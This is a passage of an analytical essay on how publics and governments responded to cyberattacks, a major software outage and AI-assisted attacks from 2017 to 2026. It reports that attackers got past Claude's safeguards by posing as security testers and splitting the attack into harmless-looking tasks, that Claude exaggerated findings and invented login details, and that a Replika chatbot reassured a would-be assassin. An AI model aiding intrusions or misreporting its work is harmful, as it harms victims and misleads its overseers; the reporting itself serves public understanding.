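Britain banned handguns after Dunblane, but no government has tried to do without the software that attackers exploit in hospitals, ports and pipelines, because the victims need it too much. People can also blame more parties for a cyberattack than for a shooting. Besides the attacker, they can blame the company that wrote the software, the victim that did not update it and, in one famous case, an intelligence agency that had kept the flaw secret.

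### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a type of *ransomware* (malicious software that locks a computer's files and demands money to release them), hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It disrupted the National Health Service (NHS) in England, although the attackers had not singled it out. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) counted at least 80 affected NHS trusts out of 236. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 had problems such as having to use pen and paper after shutting down their systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. A security researcher limited the damage that evening by activating a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

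The victims could have prevented most of this. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March, and every infected NHS organisation was using an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. NHS Digital, which oversaw the health service's computing, had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and passed none of them, but it could not force them to act. In July 2016, two official reviews had warned the Department of Health about cyberattacks. The department published its formal response a year later, after the attack.

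Microsoft also pointed to American intelligence, because the attackers had used material stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compares this to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and urges governments to report flaws to software makers instead of hoarding them. It also accepts that technology companies have the "first responsibility" for dealing with such attacks, and reminds customers to install updates.

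The American government took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. According to The Hill's *WH*, the Washington Post reported in June that the NSA had linked the attack to North Korea, and British officials also blamed North Korea in October. The homeland security adviser Tom Bossert made the American accusation in December, writing that the attack had "cost billions", as quoted in Reuters' *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

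At a White House briefing the next morning, a reporter asked Bossert how much the NSA was to blame. "No, not at all," he replied, and said North Korea had turned the flaw into a weapon and used it recklessly. He added that Brad Smith, the Microsoft president who had criticised the hoarding of flaws in May, now stood with him. Blaming North Korea gave the government and its best-known corporate critic a common enemy. It did little to punish North Korea because the United States, as Bossert admitted, had already used almost every form of pressure it had.

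### NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. It looked like ransomware but mostly destroyed data. It spread mainly through a corrupted update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many businesses in Ukraine used. The security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but multinational companies with offices there were also hit. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million.

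At first much of the blame fell on the small family firm behind M.E.Doc. Carrier Management (2017) reported that the head of Ukraine's cyber police accused the firm's employees of ignoring repeated warnings about their security and said they would face criminal responsibility. The father and daughter who ran the firm denied that their software had spread the attack, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. A law firm began gathering victims for a lawsuit.

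Ukraine's security service accused Russia of the NotPetya attack within days, but Britain and the United States did not do so until February 2018, when the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice charged six members of Russian military intelligence with this and other attacks. Its announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of the three, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its most important computer systems for about a week.

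The finding that Russia was responsible could have cost the victims a great deal of money. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who replied that the policies excluded "hostile or warlike" acts. A New Jersey trial judge ruled for Merck, finding that the exclusion covered only physical warfare between armed forces, and an appeals panel agreed, according to Sams (2023), in *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*. Merck and the insurers settled early in 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

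Insurers have since rewritten their policies. The law firm McGuireWoods (2024) describes new exclusions for attacks by states, which the Lloyd's of London market has required since March 2023. Whether a company's insurance covers the damage now depends partly on who caused it, since an accidental failure that wiped the same computers would not raise the question of war.

### SolarWinds

In December 2020 investigators found that spies had put malicious code into an official update of Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the intrusion into SolarWinds's own network to at least January 2019, so it went unnoticed for almost two years. Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, but the intruders went on to target a much smaller group, mainly for espionage. They got into the networks of nine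 federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022).

These victims were hard to blame for carelessness. After WannaCry, Microsoft and the auditors had told everyone to install updates promptly, and the Orion customers who followed this advice were the ones who gave the spies access.

American agencies said in January 2021 that the operation was probably Russian. In April, four months after the discovery, the White House (2021) formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and announced the expulsion of ten people from the Russian diplomatic mission.

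At a House hearing in February 2021, members of Congress ridiculed SolarWinds for having used the password "solarwinds123", although nobody has shown that the spies used it. A former chief executive blamed the password on an intern.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, made the most serious attempt to hold SolarWinds responsible. In October 2023 it sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the quality of the company's defences. The SEC had never brought such a case against a security chief. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) describes how the case failed. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims. He found that the SEC had relied on hindsight in judging the statements the company made after the attack, and that rules on accounting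 controls did not cover weaknesses in computer security. He allowed only the claim about a security statement on the company's website to continue. The statement described password and access policies that the SEC said the company had not followed.

The SEC then conceded that SolarWinds had followed several of the practices in the statement, and it dropped the case for good on 20 November 2025. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) explains only that the decision was at the agency's discretion and does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Tannenbaum and Rudawski, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, see it as part of a change of priorities under the new administration. The outcome suggests that a regulator will struggle to turn a foreign spying operation into a corporate fraud case, but it does not clear the company of carelessness, because no court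 decided whether the website had misled investors.

### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the American East Coast's fuel. They did not reach the equipment that controls the flow of fuel, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution and did not restart it for five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out.

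This time the FBI took three days to attribute the attack to DarkSide, a gang that supplied ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government had taken part, but that it bore some responsibility because the criminals were in Russia.

Colonial still faced questions about its own conduct. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee in June that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. He also had to defend paying a ransom of $4.4 million, about half of which the Justice Department later recovered. In 2022 the federal regulator of pipeline safety proposed fining the company almost $1 million. It argued that the shortages were worse because Colonial had not prepared properly to run the pipeline by hand.

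During the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the public feared running out of petrol, so a burst pipe could have caused the same queues. The fear ended when deliveries resumed.

### What governments changed

Officials were worried about computer security long before these attacks. GAO has listed it among the federal government's highest risks since 1997. In late 2021, agencies had still not carried out about 900 of the roughly 3,700 recommendations GAO had made on the subject since 2010. GAO's *Hacks Bring New Urgency to Moves by Congress and Agencies* (2022) credits SolarWinds and a similar attack on Microsoft's email software with speeding up action by Congress and agencies.

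President Biden signed the main executive order on 12 May 2021, the day Colonial restarted its pipeline. His staff had been working on it since SolarWinds, so the petrol queues mostly gave it a larger audience. Several American measures followed within two years, but some have since lost force:

| Measure | What it required | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, May 2021 | Security standards for software sold to the government; a board to review major incidents | The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025 and dropped a compulsory security declaration for suppliers a year later |
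| Pipeline directives, May and July 2021 | Operators must report attacks and protect their control systems | The Transportation Security Administration kept renewing them and proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 |
| Incident reporting law, March 2022 | Critical industries must report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule and postponed it to 2026 |
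| SEC disclosure rules, 2023 | Public companies must tell investors about serious incidents | Still in force after the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds |

Most of these measures apply to possible victims and suppliers. Sanctions are the main exception, because they target attackers. The European Union first used its cyber sanctions in July 2020, against people and organisations it linked to WannaCry, NotPetya and a third campaign. In 2024 it adopted a law that makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products containing software. The first duties are due to begin in September 2026.

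The NSA largely kept its powers. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws agencies may keep secret. Bossert said the government disclosed almost 90 per cent of the flaws it found.

### Experiments on anger and trust

Surveys after real attacks cannot separate the effect of the damage from the effect of knowing who did it, but several experiments have tried to. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel fictional television reports of attacks on essential services. The attacks were either conventional or cyberattacks, and only some were deadly. Cyberattacks led to strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people. Anger accounted for more of this effect than anxiety or a sense of threat did.

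Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. This is evidence against the idea that intent alone determines the response, because both kinds of attack were deliberate.

For their 2024 study of attribution, *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to attacks that varied in the suspect and in how certain the government was. Respondents were less supportive of retaliation when the government was less certain, but the size of this effect depended on the suspect. They gave allies the benefit of the doubt and were more willing to assume that rivals were guilty. If this is right, the months the US government spent confirming its case against North Korea and Russia may have made little difference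 to the public, since many people would have suspected them anyway.

An Israeli experiment with 1,022 people comes closest to explaining the rules in the table. Keren Snider and colleagues (2021) found that watching reports of cyberattacks increased support for strict regulation. People who saw a deadly attack mainly wanted the government to warn citizens, while those who saw a non-lethal one were more in favour of official oversight of security. The four attacks above caused huge losses but no confirmed deaths, and the rules that followed largely introduced oversight.

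Shandler and Miguel Gomez found that people who learned about a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf had less confidence in the government. That would fit the anger at the NSA and the Department of Health after WannaCry.

All these experiments measured first reactions, mostly to news reports that the researchers had written, and they compared cyberattacks with other attacks or with no attack. An experiment could better test the effect of intent by telling half the participants that a faulty update, rather than an attack, had caused the same damage. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which was caused by a faulty update, allows a rough comparison of this kind outside the laboratory.

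### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers against attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, roughly 40 times as many as WannaCry had hit. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Hospitals postponed operations, and most GP practices in England had trouble with their appointment and record systems, whereas WannaCry had infected 595 practices. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. NotPetya cost about $10 billion worldwide, according to an estimate that Bossert later confirmed. These figures cover different groups of companies, but the accident clearly did damage on a similar scale to the attacks.

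Many people who woke up to blank screens thought the outage was an attack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, announced within hours that this was "not a security incident or cyberattack". So the public learned the cause faster than in any of the four attacks.

Most of the blame fell on CrowdStrike because there was no attacker to share it, and the company accepted that its testing had missed the fault. Critics also faulted Microsoft for letting other companies' software run so deep inside Windows. Microsoft replied that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission required it to. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, estimated its losses at $500 million, and faced questions about why its rivals had recovered sooner.

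Delta sued CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence. CrowdStrike argued that Delta's old systems had caused the delay. Shareholders also sued. Nobody thought CrowdStrike had meant to crash the computers, but intent still mattered in the shareholders' case. A federal judge in Texas dismissed it in January 2026 because they had not shown that the company meant to deceive them.

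Attention faded quickly. In August 2024 CrowdStrike's president accepted a joke award for the year's most epic failure at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. A House subcommittee held a hearing in September, where a senior vice-president apologised and answered fairly polite questions. Congress passed no law in response. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value in the weeks after the outage but had recovered by early 2025, and the company reported that it had retained 97 per cent of its subscription revenue.

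The lasting effects of the CrowdStrike outage were technical. CrowdStrike began releasing the type of update that caused it in stages and let customers delay them. Microsoft started to redesign Windows so that security software could run outside the kernel, the most sensitive part of the system. The crash of Flight 587 similarly led to new pilot training.

This comparison rests on a single accident, which is too few to show that attacks lead to laws and accidents lead to repairs. By 2024 the United States also had new rules on reporting and software security, which left less for Congress to do. And CrowdStrike's quick explanation may have calmed people, which would have been impossible if the cause had stayed unknown for months.

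### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and an internal network at the NSA. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or resulted from an attack. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix and denied that AI agents had caused its outage.

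AI still became part of the story. Mathis (2026) reported a burst of panic buying under the headline *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* People had been hearing about AI and cyberattacks for a year, since Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude for espionage. Social media users traded jokes and conspiracy theories. One video maker told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that the disruptions gave people "a sense of helplessness" about systems they did not fully understand. That sounds like the unknown risk that Slovic and Weber described, and it did not depend on there being an attacker. A confirmed cyberattack also hit an unclassified CIA system that month, but it disrupted nothing that the public used.

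Goldstein (2026) argues in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the absence of an attacker was the frightening part. This view has some merit, because companies that depend on the same few suppliers can all fail again. But Goldstein is a commentator writing for business leaders, and no poll has yet shown that the public shares this view.

### The PHP flaws

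One of the November outages did have an indirect connection with AI. In October, security researchers using AI models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes how the PHP Foundation released emergency updates on 21 October and organisations around the world hurried to install them. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily restricted access to their sites.

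The expected wave of attacks did not come in the first days. Attackers broke into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unprotected, but as of 26 October there were no reports of large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By December, some people were calling the episode "Black October", while Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster does not settle that question. Many organisations had ignored Microsoft's fix for two months before WannaCry, but in October 2026 they acted within days, and that may be why so little happened.

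The rush to prevent an attack that never came may have caused an accident at the NSA, which had kept secret a flaw that helped to cause WannaCry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems had failed to restart after staff installed fixes prompted by the PHP alert. The agency described the outage as part of scheduled maintenance.

AI had found the flaws in this case and had not exploited them, so it could as easily have got credit as blame, and experts gave it some of both. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI made attacks much easier and was better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them.

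### Why the rules came without the fear

In February 2016, 73 per cent of Americans told Gallup that cyberterrorism was a critical threat to the country, and about eight in ten said so in early 2021, soon after the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion. Most of this concern therefore existed before WannaCry. Because Gallup asked about terrorism, the results do not show that people fear the software involved, such as Windows or SolarWinds' Orion.

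Avoiding software is also much harder than avoiding a flight. After September 11, nervous travellers could drive, and Tylenol users could switch from capsules to tablets. A hospital that distrusts its computers has nothing to switch to, and most patients don't know which programs it runs. Some people may therefore stay worried without changing their behaviour, because they have no alternative.

Familiarity probably matters more than intent. Almost everyone has seen a computer crash, so people learn little new about computers from a bigger one, just as they learn little about railways from another train wreck. The CrowdStrike outage supports this explanation, because it was an accident with no culprit and it only annoyed people for a week. If people had stayed calm about software after WannaCry only because they could blame North Korea, the outage should have frightened them more.

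The institutional response depended on insurers, security officials and company lawyers, who could write war exclusions and reporting rules without public alarm. They faced large bills, and repeated attacks held their attention. Voters had little reason to object, since the costs fell on companies. But such rules are vulnerable because few voters notice when they disappear. Hardly anyone outside the industry protested when the government dismissed its review board in January 2025, while the board was still investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

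## AI-enabled attacks by foreign states

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. Governments had taken months to name who was behind the SolarWinds and NotPetya attacks. This time the company whose model was used named the attacker, and it was the source of nearly everything the public learned about the campaign.

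### Thirty targets and a few break-ins

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in "a handful" of cases. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days investigating it, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected.

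Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. They got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be security professionals testing defences.

The percentage understates how much the attack depended on people. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. The attack could not continue without that approval. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so people had to check its work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed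 Claude, which people did. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

The story became more exaggerated as it spread, much as Kasperson and colleagues' account of amplification would predict. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number it had targeted. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) described a "fully automated" attack, although Klein said it was not. A month later, Representative Seth Magaziner told a congressional hearing that China had launched an AI-powered attack "against our country". Anthropic's written testimony for the same hearing described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

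### Doubts about the evidence

Several security experts complained that they could not check Anthropic's claims. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help other organisations find the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology companies and research labs. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender made a similar complaint in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary software could have done just as well.

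Others doubted that AI could do so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of a security company, who refused to believe that attackers could get results from the models that nobody else could get. The researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

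Doubts that AI could run such a campaign now look weak. Researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT, and in 2026 security researchers used AI to find critical flaws in PHP. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because even if a model can run such a campaign, that does not show how much of this one it ran.

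The public case against China was also largely circumstantial. Anthropic had "high confidence" in its finding, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company's November report did not explain how it had identified the group. Klein later mentioned technical overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not disclose.

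Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Anthropic gave Congress a simpler explanation, that American models were the best available.

China denied the accusation. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), Lin says he is not familiar with the details, calls such accusations groundless and says China opposes hacking.

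### Whom and what American politicians worried about

Concern in Congress focused mainly on China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about what Chinese state hackers could now do with American AI systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) noted that this would be the first time an Anthropic executive appeared before Congress on the subject. The company sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The committee's hearing announcement (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025) warned of the Chinese Communist Party's "newest efforts to weaponize AI".

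*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's record of the hearing on 17 December, shows that both parties treated China as the enemy but drew different conclusions. Nine days before the hearing, President Trump had said he would let the American company Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, used to train and run AI models. Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, called this reckless so soon after the attack. The Republican Morgan Luttrell worried more about losing speed. "If we slow down, everyone else is going to keep going," he said.

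Hardly anyone in Congress blamed Anthropic for supplying the tool. The invitation praised its "central role" in detecting the campaign, and Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, thanked it for its report. SolarWinds, by contrast, had faced ridicule in Congress and a lawsuit from the SEC. The hackers had not got in through Anthropic's own network, and Anthropic had revealed the campaign itself. Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. He thought a request to find weaknesses in a computer system should raise an alarm at once. Graham answered that the hackers had hidden their location and split the attack into pieces that looked harmless. Legitimate security testers also make such requests every day, so an automatic alarm would flag many of them.

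Anthropic's harshest critics thought it had exaggerated the danger. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the disclosure by writing that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority "tomorrow". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played by people who want *regulatory capture*", meaning rules that serve a company's interests instead of the public's. According to Fortune (2025), LeCun thought the aim was to use regulation to eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* also describes the exchange.

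LeCun had reason to suggest that Anthropic might gain. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could stop the hackers because they had to use its systems, which is an argument for models that stay under a company's control. He also asked Congress to make government testing of models permanent, and Anthropic already took part voluntarily. But a company that wanted to advertise the safety of controlled models would be unlikely to choose a case in which spies had fooled its own model. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released many open models.

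The White House adviser David Sacks had already made this charge a month before the disclosure, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Vice President JD Vance had raised a similar suspicion about AI companies in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. People therefore interpreted the attack as part of an existing dispute, as *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* would predict. The dispute continued in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's reply that some people see any regulation as capture while others see it as a limit on corporate power, and that both views are too simple.

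Some legislators worried about AI in general or about weak defences. Josh Brecheen, a Republican, expected more such attacks no matter what safeguards American companies added, because attackers would find other models. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year. All these reactions came from politicians, experts and companies, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public feared.

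### What followed the hearing

The hearing led to few immediate changes in policy. The witnesses asked for threat information to be shared faster, and Axios reported that Ogles might set up a working group. The main law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire at the end of January 2026, and Thanedar wanted to extend it for ten years.

Magaziner asked whether the country needed a minimum safety standard for AI products. Royal Hansen of Google replied by describing Google's voluntary framework. That month, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. New York's governor did sign a law on the safety of advanced AI models in December, but the legislature had passed it in June, before the campaign came to light.

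Export policy moved in the opposite direction from what Anthropic wanted. Graham argued that if China had more advanced chips, it could train its own models for attacks that American companies would not see coming. Trump nevertheless loosened the export limits on the H200 less than four weeks after the disclosure. He may have had commercial or diplomatic reasons that outweighed the attack. The attack's effect on defence spending is unknown.

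Tougher measures towards foreign users came later, though there is no evidence that the espionage campaign caused them. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Washington was debating tighter limits on exports of chips and cloud services to China. Anthropic had just accused Chinese companies of *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. In June the US government was blocking foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that LeCun compared this to banning the printing press. In September the FBI, the NSA and CISA warned that Chinese developers had copied American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to the Associated Press (2026).

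Congress kept returning to the subject. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript of a hearing that Ogles's subcommittee held on 4 June. The hearing's title referred to advanced models, AI agents and coding tools but did not name a foreign adversary.

### The Russian-aligned campaign of 2026

The best-documented later case also comes from Anthropic, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. CyberScoop calls the campaign "Russian-aligned", and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) calls it "suspected Russia-linked". Both descriptions are more cautious than "state-sponsored",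 since a group can share a government's aims without working for it.

Anthropic also concluded that criminals and state-backed hackers were increasingly using AI to carry out large parts of their attacks, often with people only supervising. This finding was about attacks in general and does not show how much of the Russian-aligned campaign Claude carried out.

The reaction to this campaign is hard to isolate because the campaign was reported alongside six other kinds of misuse, including fraud, surveillance and biological research. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, highlighted other cases. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. It also noted that an Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation two days earlier because he thought the company and its competitors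 were developing AI irresponsibly. The concern in this coverage was more about AI and its makers than about Russia.

One reason may be that an AI-run espionage campaign was no longer new, and a second case usually has less signal value than the first. Another may be the report's finding that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, which CyberScoop put at the start of its account. If that is right, naming a foreign government explains less about the danger, because restricting one rival would leave many other attackers with the same tools.

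### A reason to race or a reason to agree

When the attacker is foreign, people can use an AI-assisted attack to argue for building AI faster. They can say the attack proves that a rival will use AI aggressively, and that safety rules would slow down American companies but not the rival, which could then take the lead and attack with better models. They conclude that the government should avoid burdensome rules and deny the rival chips. Michael Coates, a security investor, told the December hearing that "the country that leads in AI will lead in the world".

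The case for staying ahead is weaker because the spies used an American model. A better Claude would also have helped them more, unless Anthropic could keep them out. Graham answered that attackers who depend on American systems are easier to watch. That is a real advantage, but it is limited because some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic acted. If he is right, safeguards and monitoring are also part of staying ahead, which weakens the claim that safety and speed are opposed.

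The rival argument is that both governments have reason to fear the same tools, especially if criminals can use them too, and could agree on common rules. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reached a similar agreement in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, when they signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In September 2015, after huge thefts of American data that officials blamed on China, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

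These precedents also show that such rules are difficult when violations are hard to detect. Countries could detect most tests in the atmosphere from far away, but the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Misuse of an AI model is even easier to hide. China's denial need not rule out an agreement, since it had also denied stealing commercial secrets before the 2015 agreement. But the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a threat. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* describes a post, from an account that often signals official Chinese thinking, which said all parties should jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition". After a year of accusations, the two governments were still planning talks on AI before Xi's visit to the United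 States on 24 September 2026.

### Survey experiments and rallies

People do not necessarily see investing in military AI and cooperating with China as opposites. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, some of whom read short messages about competition with China. On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should both invest more in military AI and work with China to avoid an arms race. Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race favoured cooperation over investment. How politicians describe the rivalry may therefore affect public opinion as much as the rivalry itself does. But the survey took place years before ChatGPT, and nobody in it read about an attack.

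In the Israeli experiment by Snider and colleagues, non-lethal attacks made people favour oversight, which is some evidence against the idea that an outside enemy makes people reject rules. But those rules were about protecting computers, and people might feel differently about rules that slow down their own country's AI companies.

John Mueller, whose later work on terrorism is described above, argued in 1970 that presidents gain support after sudden, dramatic international events that directly involve the country. George W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51 per cent just before September 11 to 86 per cent a few days after it. Such a rally in support could help a president who wanted to build AI faster, but also one who wanted new rules for it, because people rally behind the leader more than behind a particular policy.

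The espionage campaign was unlikely to rally the public behind the president. It killed nobody, caused no visible disruption and became public two months after Anthropic found it. The political scientist Richard Brody argued that rallies depend on opposition politicians holding back their criticism, but at the December hearing Thanedar, a Democrat, attacked Trump's chip decision in his opening statement.

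None of these studies measured how an AI-assisted attack by a named country affects support for AI safety rules. An experiment could describe the same break-in to all participants but blame Chinese spies in one version, American criminals in another and an unknown group in a third. Participants would then say whether they wanted stricter rules for AI companies, faster AI development or limits on chip exports. If the Chinese version increased support only for faster development and export limits, the first argument would have much better evidence than it does now.

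## The first attacks and crimes with AI tools, 2023 to early 2026

The public could see little of the harm that state hackers did with Claude. Individuals using AI tools have caused harm that is much easier to see, including two explosions and a very large number of fake sexual images. New rules followed the fake images and a fake telephone call, but apparently none followed the violence.

### The intruder at Windsor Castle

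On Christmas Day 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December exchanging messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the Replika app. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital.

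*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) quotes or describes many of the messages. When Chail asked whether he was mad, the chatbot replied that it did not think so, and when he asked about acting earlier than planned, it reassured him. It also replied that his purpose was to live. Chail told police he had given himself up because he remembered that message, and the judge accepted this. The app therefore seems to have both encouraged the attack and helped to end it.

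Chail formed his plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow in November, before he joined Replika on 2 December. One psychiatrist thought his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. But the judge found that the idea of killing the Queen came before his mental illness. The headline of a news agency report in the Jersey Evening Post, *Star Wars fan encouraged to kill late Queen by AI chatbot jailed*, gave the chatbot a more prominent role than the judge did.

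Within days of the arrest, long before the messages came out in court, the Home Office announced a review of the law on crossbows, and in 2024 it asked for evidence on whether owners should need a licence. The case does not seem to have led to a similar review of companion chatbots. Italy's data protection authority had acted against Replika in February 2023, but its reason was the risk to children and emotionally fragile users.

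### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck, which exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Officials concluded from his writings that he had not meant to kill anyone else, according to Police1.

Six days later Sheriff Kevin McMahill announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT in his planning. He called this a "game changer" and the first such case he knew of in the United States, CBS News reported. OpenAI said it was "saddened", according to Latin Times. The company added that ChatGPT had supplied only information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal activity.

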